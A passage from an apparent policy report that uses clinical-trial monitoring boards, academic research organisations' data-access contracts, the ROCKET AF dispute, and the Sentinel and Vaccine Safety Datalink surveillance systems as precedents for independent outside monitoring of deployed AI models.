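According to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, the board recommended in 2000 and 2001 that the women be told that protection for the heart no longer looked likely, but that the trial continue because the overall balance was still uncertain. In 2002 the breast cancer results crossed their boundary and the global index was also unfavourable. The trial of the combined hormones ended that July, after the women had taken their pills for an average of 5.6 years instead of the planned 8.5.

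*State of the evidence 2017* gives the hazard ratio for breast cancer as 1.26, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.59. That was about eight extra cases a year for every 10,000 women on the hormones. Heart disease, strokes and blood clots had also risen. An interval that reaches 1.00 would be weak evidence for approving a drug, and a board that required equal proof of harm and benefit might have continued the trial. But these women were healthy when they enrolled, and the main benefit they had hoped for had not appeared. Longer follow-up supports the decision to stop. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports a later hazard ratio of 1.28 for the same combination, with a narrower interval of 1.11 to 1.48.

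### The case against stopping early for benefit

Trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work tend to exaggerate how well it works. The estimated effect rises and falls as results come in, and a board is most likely to stop when it happens to be high. If the trial had continued, results from later patients would probably have brought it closer to the truth, as happened to the apparent 41% reduction in LIGHT, the trial of a weight-loss pill.

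In a 2010 review, Bassler, Briel and colleagues measured the effect by comparing 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was, on average, 0.71 times that in the others. So if the completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events.

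This comparison probably overstates the bias somewhat, because trials that run to the end are more likely to have had unimpressive early results, which likely makes their average a little too low. Strict early boundaries make early stops rarer but don't remove the bias, because a small trial can only cross a threshold of 4.56 if its estimate is very large. Dworkin and colleagues mention that statisticians have methods to correct estimates after an early stop, though people often remember the original figure.

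Stopping early also leaves less data on side effects and on whether the benefit lasts. But if the treatment works, continuing the trial keeps it from patients in the control group. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots from stroke patients' brains, which stopped after 174 of a planned 690 patients had completed follow-up. The odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure, and 2.28 times once the 47 other patients already enrolled were included. Those 47 were too few to show whether the estimate would have held over the full trial. To find out, the investigators would have had to withhold the procedure, which probably prevents disability, from about half of the remaining patients.

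### Stopping for futility, and the aducanumab reversal

A board may also recommend stopping a trial for futility, which means the trial has little chance of showing a benefit, even if the treatment is doing no harm. Stopping spares patients the burden of a pointless trial and frees the money for something else. It does not raise the risk of a false positive, but it can end a trial of a treatment that works.

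The usual measure is conditional power, the chance that the trial will end with a significant benefit given the results so far. It depends on an assumption about the patients still to come:

conditional power = Φ( (z√t + θ(1 − t) − c) / √(1 − t) )

Here t is the fraction of the information collected so far, z is the current result with benefit counted as positive, and c is the threshold at the end. The symbol θ is the average z that the finished trial would reach if the assumption were true, and Φ converts the answer into a probability. Suppose a trial was designed to have a 90% chance of success if the drug worked as well as the organisers hoped. Halfway through, z is 0.5, and it needs to be 1.96 at the end. Conditional power is about 51% if the remaining patients benefit as much as the organisers hoped, 4% if the current trend continues, and 1% if the drug does nothing from now on.

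Ciolino and colleagues report that boards typically consider a trial futile when conditional power is below 10% or 20%, and advise against making this rule binding. The trial in the example would pass or fail depending on the assumption, so the organisers need to choose the assumption before they see results. In CAST, conditional power for moricizine in the main trial had dropped below 10% by the time the board recommended stopping, which supported the evidence of harm.

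Aducanumab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease, shows how much can depend on the assumption. Its maker, Biogen, ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients between them. The plan set the threshold for futility at 20% and called for pooling the two trials' results to predict how each would end, which assumed the drug was working about equally well in both. Biogen and its partner Eisai stopped both trials in March 2019, after an analysis of the 1,748 patients who had had time to finish treatment by December 2018.

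In October Biogen announced that, with more data, EMERGE had succeeded after all. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo. ENGAGE still showed no benefit. Biogen attributed the difference largely to patients who joined late and received more of the drug. This explanation was possible but hard to test once the trials had ended. The FDA's outside advisers rejected the case that the drug helped patients. The agency still approved it in June 2021, on evidence that it removed a protein from the brain. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

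The board's futility finding took effect quickly because Biogen had agreed to the criterion beforehand and stood to save a lot of money by stopping. The board had no comparable influence after the trials ended, when Biogen held the full data and could run new analyses and take them to the regulator.

### The board advises and somebody else decides

No board in these cases had the power to end a trial. Mütze and Friede say that sponsors usually but not always follow a board's recommendations. That leaves open what happens when a sponsor doesn't want to follow a recommendation, or wants to stop a trial for its own reasons.

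A monitoring board's charter can limit its power to stop a trial. BEST-Fluids compared two intravenous fluids in about 800 kidney transplant patients in Australia and New Zealand. Collins, Fahim and colleagues (2020), in *Study Protocol for Better Evidence for Selecting Transplant Fluids (BEST-Fluids)*, state that the charter left the investigators with "sole decision-making responsibility" for changing or stopping the trial. The trial also had no formal statistical rule for stopping, so the board had no agreed threshold to cite. To influence the decision, it could rely only on its members' standing with their colleagues. As far as the protocol shows, this did not become a problem, because the board had recommended continuing every time. The sponsor was also a university, and the company that supplied the fluids had no role in oversight. A charter like this would be riskier if the people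 making the decision had a product to sell.

Board members can also disagree about whether to stop a trial. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes split votes as very common and suggests that the sponsor consult a second group of advisers. The Women's Health Initiative also tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy, and its board was divided over whether to stop that trial. The National Institutes of Health ended it in 2004 because strokes had increased and there was no sign that oestrogen protected the heart. A public health agency could reasonably settle the disagreement, but a company would have had a financial incentive to follow whichever advice was much better for its sales.

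CONVINCE shows how little a board can do when the sponsor wants to stop. The trial compared a slow-release form of verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, with older and cheaper treatments in more than 16,000 patients. The drug company sponsoring the trial closed it two years early for commercial reasons, not because of any finding about safety or benefit, and made the decision before anyone had unblinded the results. The board could not keep the trial going because its authority covered the interpretation of the data, while the company controlled the money. There had been 364 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs, but the trial had ended too soon to establish whether the treatments were equivalent, which was the question the patients had accepted risks to help answer.

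The monitoring board for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial in the United States had more success, although its dispute was over publicity, not stopping the trial. On 22 March 2021 the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease. The board had seen more recent data that put efficacy between 69% and 74%, and it wrote to the company and government officials to object. Within a day the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the board's concern public. By 25 March AstraZeneca had released a fuller analysis, which put efficacy at 76%.

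The correction was small, and the dispute may have done more damage to confidence in the vaccine than the original figure would have. But the board got the company to publish up-to-date results within three days, despite having no formal power over its announcements. It could do this because it had the current data and because the government institute that appointed it was willing to speak publicly. AstraZeneca also needed the FDA to trust its results to supply the vaccine in the United States. A board that answered only to the company would have had to keep quiet or break its promise of confidentiality.

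## How do academic research organisations get and keep access to the data?

A monitoring board receives its data under a charter, while an academic research organisation gets access through a contract with the sponsor. Some contracts put the whole database on the university's computers. Under others, the sponsor keeps the data and shows the professors its analyses. Trials run under either kind of contract can appear in a journal with a professor as first author, and readers often can't tell from the paper who held the data.

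### What the units do

*The TIMI Study Group's Contributions to the Advancement of Cardiology* (Kato and Goto, 2021) traces academic research organisations to the 1980s, when a few groups began running international trials. One of the first was the TIMI Study Group at Brigham and Women's Hospital, a Harvard affiliate in Boston. It started in 1984 with a trial of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, and has since run more than 70 trials with about 400,000 patients. A US government institute paid for the important early trials, but TIMI now also tests new drugs for companies.

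TIMI offers companies help with almost every stage of a trial. According to the TIMI Study Group's *Academic Trial Leadership*, its cardiologists help write the protocol, the consent form and the statistical plan, train the hospitals and answer doctors' questions at any hour. They also identify members for the monitoring board and draft its charter. When the trial ends, its organisers lock the database so that nobody can change the records, and TIMI's statisticians analyse the results with the sponsoring company. TIMI will then support the company in its dealings with the regulator. TIMI is so closely involved that it would be an odd choice to judge whether the trial should stop.

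The Duke Clinical Research Institute in North Carolina does similar work on a larger scale. It had 1,100 employees and 200 faculty members, most of them part-time, according to *Corporate Research at Duke* (McKinney, 2015). Duke University received $215 million for corporate research in 2011, almost twice as much as any other US university, and about three-quarters of it went through the institute.

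Oxford's Clinical Trial Service Unit belongs to the university's Nuffield Department of Population Health, which employs about 600 people. The department says it chooses its studies for scientific reasons and then looks for money, some of it from companies. Its *Strategy for ensuring independence of research* (2024) lists £106 million and £182 million from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim for two kidney disease trials.

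These units have some bargaining power because they offer companies some things that commercial contractors can't. McKinney says the main attractions of Duke's institute are its experienced faculty and its "independent perspective". He lists as a challenge the requirement that the institute hold a complete data set which it can analyse and publish from. A company that dislikes the requirement can go elsewhere, as many did when commercial contractors took most of the market.

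### Who holds the database

A university has the most control when it is the trial's legal sponsor and collects the data itself. Oxford did this in REVEAL, which tested Merck's cholesterol drug anacetrapib in 30,449 people with diseased arteries. Merck provided £108 million and worked with Oxford and the TIMI Study Group on the design. *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)* (Landray, 2017) reports that Merck could comment on draft papers but had no other role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Clinic staff entered each patient's details directly into the study's computer system, and Oxford's policy is that the department controls the databases of its studies, so Oxford didn't have to ask Merck for the data.

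Oxford has used this freedom to publish results that its funders can't have wanted. Merck and Roche each paid a quarter of the cost of the Heart Protection Study, and public and charitable funders paid the rest. The trial found that Merck's statin prevented heart attacks and strokes and that Roche's vitamins had no effect. Merck later spent £53 million on an Oxford trial of niacin, another cholesterol treatment, which found that the drug caused serious side effects and didn't benefit the heart.

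More often the company or its contractor runs the database and gives the university a copy at the end. *Mavacamten in Patients With Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Referred for Septal Reduction* describes one such trial, of a Bristol Myers Squibb heart drug. After the last patient's final visit in May 2024, the organisers locked the database and sent a complete copy to the Cleveland Clinic, where an independent statistician analysed it. *Consistent Reduction in Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction With Cangrelor* reports that the Harvard Clinical Research Institute received the database from a trial of the anti-clotting drug cangrelor and validated the analyses.

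With a full copy of the trial data, a university can catch an error in the company's calculations or an inconvenient result the company left out. It can't easily tell whether the records were right before the database was locked, and it gets them too late to protect anyone in the trial. A deployed AI model keeps producing new data, with no equivalent of a trial's final patient visit, so a university monitor relying on copies would need a new one every few days or weeks.

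A copy can also take a long time to arrive. Novartis sponsored VALUE, a blood-pressure trial that ended in 2004, and Oslo University Hospital took over the database in 2011 under a written legal agreement. *Low Achieved Systolic Blood Pressure Related to Kidney Protection* reports that in 2016, twelve years after the trial ended, one of the researchers converted the variables by hand from the company's file format into one they could use locally.

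In the weakest arrangement, the company keeps the database and does the analysis, while academics advise on the design and write or edit the paper. Novo Nordisk did this in a recent trial of coramitug, an antibody for a rare heart disease. *Coramitug, a Humanized Monoclonal Antibody for the Treatment of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* states that the company chose the hospitals, maintained the database and performed all the analyses. As checks, a contract research company, ICON, separately analysed the main outcomes, and three authors had direct access to the data and vouched for them. AstraZeneca also did its own analyses in THALES, a stroke trial, but an executive committee directed them, and *Ischemic Benefit and Hemorrhage Risk of Ticagrelor-Aspirin Versus Aspirin* reports that its first author had full access to the data.

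In *Improving academic leadership and oversight in large industry-sponsored clinical trials*, Goldenberg, Spyropoulos and colleagues (2010) explain why access of this kind may achieve little even when the company is willing. A steering committee of professors usually has no statisticians or computer systems of its own, so it relies on the company and its contractor to check the company's results. They propose that a contractor should run the hospital sites and manage the data while an academic research organisation verifies the analysis. Two of them led a contractor and two led an academic unit, so they stood to gain from the idea. They are right that someone has to pay for the checking, but their proposal leaves the original records with a business that the sponsor pays.

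A famous university's name on a trial is weak evidence of which arrangement applied. In a large trial of the cholesterol drug alirocumab, Duke's institute led only the panel that judged whether patients' illnesses counted as outcomes, without knowing who had taken the drug. *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Alirocumab After Acute Coronary Syndrome* credits the analysis to an independent academic statistician, though a reader who saw Duke's name might have assumed that Duke had checked the results.

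### What the contracts say

Medical journals have tried to improve the contracts by setting conditions for publication. In October 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose guidelines more than 500 journals used, issued tougher rules on company-funded trials. Under these rules, researchers who write up a trial conducted at several hospitals should have access to all its data, they or an independent committee should control what is published, and investigators should take a full part in the design.

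*A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements* (Schulman, Seils and colleagues, 2002) examined whether universities' contracts met these rules. Between November 2001 and January 2002, the researchers interviewed officials at 108 of the 122 US medical schools in the national association. The typical school had signed 103 agreements for such trials in the previous year. For each requirement, the researchers calculated a compliance score, in effect the percentage of a school's agreements that included it.

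The median score for authors' access to all the trial data was 1%, though a quarter of schools scored 21% or more. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* also reports survey medians of 40% for clauses on editorial control of the paper, and below 1% for an independent publications committee or a guarantee that results would be published. Where the university coordinated the whole trial, 50% of contracts gave authors access to all the data.

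Most contracts did give a hospital access to its own patients' records. In an interview for Relias Media's *Industry-sponsored studies may need more protections*, Schulman said this was no use because if Duke has 50 patients in a trial of 10,000, an analysis of those 50 "doesn't mean anything". He added that a university's contracts office often settled the terms with the company's lawyers without asking the researchers.

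The 1% figure probably slightly overstates the problem. The editors' new rules were at most a few months old, so schools had signed most of these contracts before the rules existed. A company can also share more data than its contract requires. But an investigator without the clause has no right to insist on access, and is most likely to need that right when the results are bad for the company. The survey also suggests that few universities had been asking for full access before the editors did.

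For *Academic medical centers' standards for clinical-trial agreements with industry* (2005), Mello, Clarridge and Studdert asked administrators at 107 medical schools which terms they would accept in contracts with companies sponsoring trials. More than 85% would refuse to let the company revise the paper or decide whether to publish it. They were much more divided over subtler kinds of control. Half would let the company write the first draft, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses. While 41% would accept a ban on sharing the data with third parties after the trial, 34% would refuse one. In the previous year, 17% had had at least one dispute about control of the data or access to them after signing a contract.

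The journals can enforce their rules only at the end, when a paper is submitted, and they rely on what its authors tell them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to describe the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. This helps readers spot a trial that the company controlled, but a company that did everything can meet the requirement by disclosing that.

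### Who analyses company-funded trials

In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (2018), Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues recorded who took part in each stage of 200 late-stage trials. These were the most recent trials in leading general medical journals that companies had funded entirely and that had at least one academic author. The papers dated from July 2014 to April 2017.

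| Stage | Trials involving the company | Trials involving academic authors |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 183 (92%) | 167 (84%) |
| Data analysis | 146 (73%) | 79 (40%) |
| Reporting | 173 (87%) | 197 (99%) |

In the 200 trials, academics almost always helped write the paper but were usually not involved in the analysis it was based on. They did everything without the company or a contract research organisation in only 8 trials.

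The researchers also surveyed the lead academic on each trial, and 80 of the 200 responded. Of these, 29 (36%) said that academics had the final say on the design. One respondent said that company staff generally listened to the steering committee but did not need its approval before finalising the protocol. On another trial, however, the sponsor didn't want a placebo group but gave way when the academics insisted on one for safety reasons.

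Few respondents complained of lost freedom. Nine had disagreed with the company, mostly over design or reporting, and three said it had delayed publication. One wrote that the sponsor had not approved a further report. Sixty-seven were still working with the company or would do so again. The true number of problems may be higher, because people who have fallen out with a company may prefer not to discuss it, and the lead academics on 165 of the 200 trials had other financial ties to the funder. Still, most of these professors do not seem to have felt bullied, and they valued the money for research and the prominent publications.

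Their answers about data are more worrying. Sixty-three of the 80 said they had access to the entire dataset, and 56 of those had used it. But one reported having "access to all the data but did not have access to the database", because company staff ran every analysis on the company's system. An academic in that position can request useful analyses but has to trust the results. In five trials, the paper credited the lead academic with access that he or she denied having. In three more, the paper said that the authors vouched for data to which the lead academic had not had access.

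Journals had let authors be vague about their access to data. Of 144 papers stating that some or all authors had access, only nine specified what kind of data, and two of those mentioned raw data. Rasmussen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of trials in *The Lancet*, which compared 69 protocols with the published papers. The protocols for 67 trials did not mention academics' access to the data, but 64 of the papers indicated that at least one academic author had it.

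A later study of 600 highly cited trials, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023), found academics or other outsiders involved in the analysis more often. Company staff alone had analysed 113 of the 303 trials funded only by industry, or 37%. The two studies chose their trials and classified analysts differently, so they don't show that practice has improved.

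### Oxford's rule on personal payments

A contract that protects a university's access to data may not protect its researchers' judgement. Oxford tries to remove the temptation of paid work for drug companies. Oxford Population Health's *Acceptance of Honoraria Payments and Participation in Industry Meetings* states that the department does not accept personal honoraria, directly or indirectly, from the pharmaceutical and food industries. For scientific meetings, it seeks only travel and accommodation costs, which are paid to the university. Staff may give drug companies unpaid advice if two senior colleagues approve.

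The rule has become firmer. The trial unit's earlier guidelines, CTSU (2014), "strongly recommended" that staff decline most honoraria and acknowledged that managers could not insist. The department still only advises staff not to hold shares directly in drug companies that their research might affect.

Duke set a limit instead of a ban. According to McKinney's slides, faculty must report outside income of $5,000 or more, and they face restrictions on leading a trial if that income reaches $25,000 or if they hold any share options or private equity. Duke's approach makes it easier to recruit experts who already advise companies, while Oxford's is simpler to check and leaves less room for argument about whether a fee was large enough to matter.

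Neither approach deals with the university's own income. An Oxford researcher who annoys Boehringer Ingelheim loses no fee, but the company funds trials that employ the researcher's colleagues.

### ROCKET AF and the faulty blood test

ROCKET AF shows what can go wrong when a respected academic unit has a large role in a trial. Duke's institute carried out the trial for Bayer and the Johnson & Johnson company Janssen, the manufacturers of the anti-clotting drug rivaroxaban (Xarelto). It compared rivaroxaban with an older drug, warfarin, in more than 14,000 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The results, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011, helped persuade regulators to approve rivaroxaban for preventing strokes.

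Warfarin is difficult to use because too little allows clots and too much causes bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using the INR, a measure of how slowly a patient's blood clots. The trial measured it with a portable device, the INRatio, which was the subject of an FDA recall in December 2014. Healio's *Efficacy, safety outcomes in ROCKET AF unaffected by device malfunction* (2016) summarises the recall notice, which warned that the INRatio could give lower readings than a laboratory test in patients with certain conditions, such as an abnormal proportion of red blood cells.

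A reading that was too low could lead a doctor to give a patient too much warfarin, and the patient might bleed. This would make rivaroxaban look safer. CBS News reported that the two drugs had caused similar amounts of major bleeding overall in the trial, but that patients on rivaroxaban had fewer fatal bleeds and fewer bleeds in the brain. A faulty device could create this kind of apparent safety advantage.

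*Data on trial of anticoagulant is to be reanalyzed* (Cohen, 2015) made the problem widely known and reported that the European Medicines Agency was investigating. In December 2015, Duke announced that further analyses agreed with the original results, and it published its reanalysis in February 2016. Its researchers had searched the patients' records for the conditions named in the recall notice. According to The Hospitalist, 5,294 patients (37%) had at least one of these conditions and 8,942 had none. The comparison between the drugs gave much the same result in both groups. Rivaroxaban was no worse than warfarin at preventing strokes, and overall bleeding was similar.

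This was a sensible test, because if the device had distorted the results, the distortion should have been greater among patients with conditions that interfered with its readings. But the test was indirect, because it relied on the recall notice to identify the right patients and didn't measure how far the readings were wrong.

Critics objected to who had done the work. Thomas Marciniak, a former FDA reviewer, told *The BMJ* that he would not rely on reanalyses by Duke, the companies or the FDA. Drug Discovery and Development quotes him as saying that "the only solution that would lead to unbiased analyses" was to release the original data. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that Harlan Krumholz, a professor of medicine at Yale, wanted the journal to attach a formal warning to the paper at once and independent experts to investigate. The FDA was also in an awkward position because Robert Califf,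 who had helped lead the trial while heading Duke's institute, was the nominee to run the agency while it reviewed the data.

Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist in Los Angeles, said in The Hospitalist's *New ROCKET-AF review claims faulty INR monitoring device didn’t affect results* that an independent party should ideally do the reanalysis, but he doubted that the reanalysis would change the balance of benefit and risk. He pointed out that Duke itself had once been the independent party, when it rechecked another group's trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

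The dispute then turned to what Duke and the companies had disclosed. In March 2016 *The New York Times* reported an accusation by lawyers suing the drug's makers that Duke's published reanalysis had left out laboratory readings. The readings came from blood samples taken from thousands of patients in the trial and allowed a direct check on the device. Duke and Johnson & Johnson said they had worked independently of each other. The journal's editors said they had not known about the laboratory data but stood by the reanalysis.

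Cohen later reported that Janssen had known of problems with the device but had not given the FDA its data on them before the drug's approval. The Pharmaceutical Journal adds that Janssen had started a programme to check the device's accuracy while the trial was running, and that neither its partner Bayer nor the trial's monitoring board knew the device was faulty. The companies responded by citing Duke's finding that the device had not affected the outcome.

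Regulators eventually agreed with Duke about the drug. The European Medicines Agency concluded in February 2016 that the device had made only a marginal difference to the results, and the FDA reached a similar conclusion that October after its own analysis. The fault probably had not hidden a dangerous drug, but the critics still had good reason to complain. Patients on warfarin may have received the wrong dose because of a device that Janssen had doubts about, and the monitoring board could not consider the problem because nobody had told it. Duke's reputation was also at stake in the trial, so its reassurance convinced fewer people than the same analysis from an unconnected group would have.

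### Sharing the data after publication

Releasing the data, as Marciniak proposes, would let anyone repeat an analysis, but this is still rare. Siena and colleagues examined 600 trials, 371 of which came with a promise to share data. Only 16 of those had data available when the researchers checked, and only one of the 303 trials funded entirely by industry was among them. Many of the other promises required people to request the data from the authors or the company, and the data from 45 trials would not be available until the product had been approved. Some requests might well succeed, but a critic could wait years for an answer.

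A university that holds a trial's data may not be free to share them. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Data Sharing* directs outside researchers to the sponsor's policy or to Vivli, a platform for requesting trial data. The Cleveland Clinic had a complete copy of the mavacamten database, but the authors declared that they would not make the data available to any researcher seeking to reproduce the results.

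Companies can reduce suspicion by letting someone else decide who gets the data. According to Fierce Biotech's *Bristol-Myers enlists Duke's CRO to help it share trial data*, Bristol Myers Squibb asked Duke's faculty to review requests for its trial data and make the final decision, using criteria the company had set. Researchers also need the time and skill to use the data. Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016) reported that researchers had made little early use of the platforms for sharing patient data.

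### Contract terms that give real control

A university can have "full access" under either column of this table, so the phrase means little until someone reads the contract.

| Question | Nominal access | Real control |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the data? | On the company's system, where authors may look at them | On the university's computers, complete and patient by patient |
| When do they arrive? | Once the company has finished its own analysis | As staff collect them, or by a date in the contract |
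| Who analyses them? | Company staff, at the authors' request | Statisticians employed by the university, who can run any analysis they like |
| Who decides on publication? | The company must approve | The company may comment within a fixed period, such as 30 days |
| What else must the company hand over? | Nothing beyond the trial database | Anything that casts doubt on the data, including equipment faults |
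| Who can check the work later? | Whoever the company allows | An independent group chosen without the company's consent |

Holding the data matters most, because a university that has the data can continue its work even if its relationship with the company breaks down. The right to publish also needs careful wording. Eight of the academics in Rasmussen's survey said the contracts for their trials let the company comment on the paper but not veto it. But in six of those trials, company employees were co-authors. Authors normally have to approve a paper before it is published, so the company may have had a veto anyway.

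The duty to hand over other evidence would be the hardest to enforce. Duke might not have learned about Janssen's separate checks on the device even from a complete copy of the ROCKET AF database, and a university can't request a document it doesn't know exists. The contract would have to require the company to report such problems to both the university and the monitoring board within a set number of days, and set a penalty for failing to do so. An AI company's contract with a university monitor would need a similar clause, since the company's engineers would usually be the first to learn that the usage records were incomplete or wrong.

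## What would there be to measure in a deployed AI model?

The closest medical precedent for monitoring a deployed AI model is safety surveillance, in which public agencies track drugs and vaccines already on sale. The United States has two large systems, Sentinel (mostly for drugs) and the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Both let outsiders search the records of millions of people for signs of harm without the records leaving the organisations that hold them. Those organisations are mostly insurers and health-care providers, which have little reason to protect a particular drug, whereas the company that makes an AI model often holds the records of its use too.

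### How surveillance works

The simplest surveillance relies on people to report problems, as the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) does. Davis (2013) explains in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that such reports can rarely establish that a vaccine caused an illness, because many cases go unreported, some diagnoses are unconfirmed, and nobody counts the people who had the vaccine without trouble. Fifty reports of seizures are hard to interpret without knowing whether ten thousand or ten million children had the injection, and how many would have had a seizure anyway.

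Harm from two medical products led US agencies to look for such harm more actively. Rofecoxib, the painkiller in the VIGOR trial, stayed on sale until 2004, although some researchers argue that its danger to the heart was visible up to four years earlier. More than 500,000 infants received Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine, before its withdrawal in 1999. Studies found that a rare bowel obstruction was over 20 times as common in the 3 to 14 days after vaccination as in unvaccinated infants.

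In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build an active system, which became Sentinel. The FDA lists the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, a Harvard affiliate, as the lead of Sentinel's coordinating centre. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes the procedure. Insurers convert their records into a common format. When the FDA has a question, the centre sends each insurer a program to run on its own computers, then combines the summary results the insurers return. In April 2024 the system covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing.

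Before the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk of an approved drug, it has to decide whether Sentinel could answer the question. If so, the FDA plans to do the study there, so the company doesn't produce the evidence. From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel's work contributed to one product withdrawal and four changes to drug labels, and in 17 studies the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. The centre publishes its results, so outsiders can check them. Sentinel's main weakness is that it relies on insurance claims, which contain too little clinical detail for some studies.

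The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in 1990, works in a similar way but faster. Eleven health-care organisations supply data and two more supply expertise, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*, and researchers analyse new data every week. Davis says that each site's weekly file had only five to ten variables, such as how many people had the vaccine and how many then had a particular illness. Investigators always wanted more variables, but he warns against adding them because larger requests take longer and cost more. An AI monitor might likewise do well to negotiate for a few weekly counts before asking for anything elaborate.

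### An alarm that held up, and one that faded

The MMRV vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in one injection, came on the market in 2005. The Datalink's analysts saw more seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination. They had expected some increase, because an earlier study had found the same pattern with the older measles vaccine. But Davis reports that children who had the combined injection were about twice as likely to have a seizure as those who had the same protection in two injections (relative risk 1.98, confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Further analyses confirmed the result, and the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children unless parents preferred the combination.

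A later alarm was about strokes among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. The Datalink detected it in late 2022, and the CDC and FDA announced it in January 2023. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal weakened over eight weeks and met the criteria for an alarm only intermittently. Vaccinated people seemed to have unusually few strokes in the later weeks used for comparison, which could have made an ordinary rate just after vaccination look high. *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration* reports that the FDA and the European regulator found no increase in their own databases.

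*Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,933 strokes at a large Californian health system. It compared the rate of strokes in the 21 days after the Pfizer booster with the rate at other times, and found a ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.12. Over 42 days, one group did show an increase, people under 65 who had a flu vaccine on the same day. Staff read the medical records of the 37 strokes in that group and found that 13 were the wrong kind of stroke or did not meet the criteria at all. With those removed, the estimated risk was still about double, but the interval now included the possibility of no effect.

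A false alarm like this is tolerable if it leads to further checks and not straight to a withdrawal, but it can still be awkward to handle in public. A letter from the Office of Senator Ron Johnson (2026) dates the first statistically significant signal to 27 November 2022, weeks before the announcement. Agencies that publish every signal will frighten people over noise, but those that wait can seem to be hiding something. An AI monitor would face the same choice and should decide when to publish signals before its first alarm.

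### Are the two systems still running?

Both were still operating in 2026, though neither looks secure. In March the FDA awarded Harvard Pilgrim a new Sentinel contract, which BidPulsar lists at about $31.7 million. Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026) describes it as a stopgap to maintain a system that Congress requires. By comparison, Harvard Medical School reported that an earlier contract could reach $220 million over five years.

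The Vaccine Safety Datalink has a political problem because the CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services, is run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has campaigned against vaccines. In KFF Health News' *What RFK Jr. Isn’t Talking About*, a department spokesperson called the Datalink and VAERS "designed to fail" and promised new systems. The same article puts the budget for the whole vaccine safety system at around $20 million in most years. In October 2026 the department announced a contract to update VAERS and proposed paying doctors to file reports to it, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*.

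Government scientists have also lost control over some of their findings. Jones (2026), in *FDA blocked publication of COVID, shingles vaccine research findings*, reports that the FDA withdrew studies of vaccine safety from publication. The department said that the conclusions went beyond the data. Whether or not that is true, public money doesn't guarantee a monitor's independence, because it protects the monitor from the companies but exposes it to politicians.

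### Three kinds of deployment data

To copy these systems for AI, a monitor would first have to find out who has the records. Stein and colleagues sort the information a deployment produces into three kinds.

| Kind of data | Examples | Who usually holds it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration: where the model is in use | Requests by industry or region; products built on the model | The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company | Competitors could exploit it |
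| Usage: what people do with it | Conversations; the tools the model can operate; complaints | The company behind the app, and often the host | Users expect privacy |
| Impact and incidents: what happens as a result | Fraud, injuries, unfair hiring, job losses | Users, the people affected, hospitals, employers, police | The evidence is scattered and reporting is mostly voluntary |

OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and also makes the app, so it holds most of the integration and usage data. In other cases the data are split between companies, as when Microsoft hosted a model from the French company Mistral or Duolingo built a language-learning product on GPT-4. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, there may be no central record of how they use it. An agreement between a university and one developer would therefore cover that developer's own products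 well but miss much of the rest of the market.

The bigger problem is linking use to harm. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, each patient has a study number that links a vaccination to any later diagnosis. Nothing similar links a conversation with an AI model to its consequences. An AI company may know that someone asked about a lethal dose of a painkiller, and a hospital may know that someone took an overdose, but neither can tell whether it was the same person. So even with full access to conversations, a university monitor could count harmful outputs but not the harm they caused.

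Volunteers could supply some of the missing data by donating their conversations and agreeing to follow-up. Stein and colleagues mention data donation with consent as one way to respect privacy, and researchers have already built WildChat, a public collection of conversations. But people who use AI to commit fraud are unlikely to volunteer.

It also matters who the monitor is. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. This counts in favour of Sentinel's approach, in which the monitor sends its program to the company and gets back only totals.

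### Summarising conversations without people reading them

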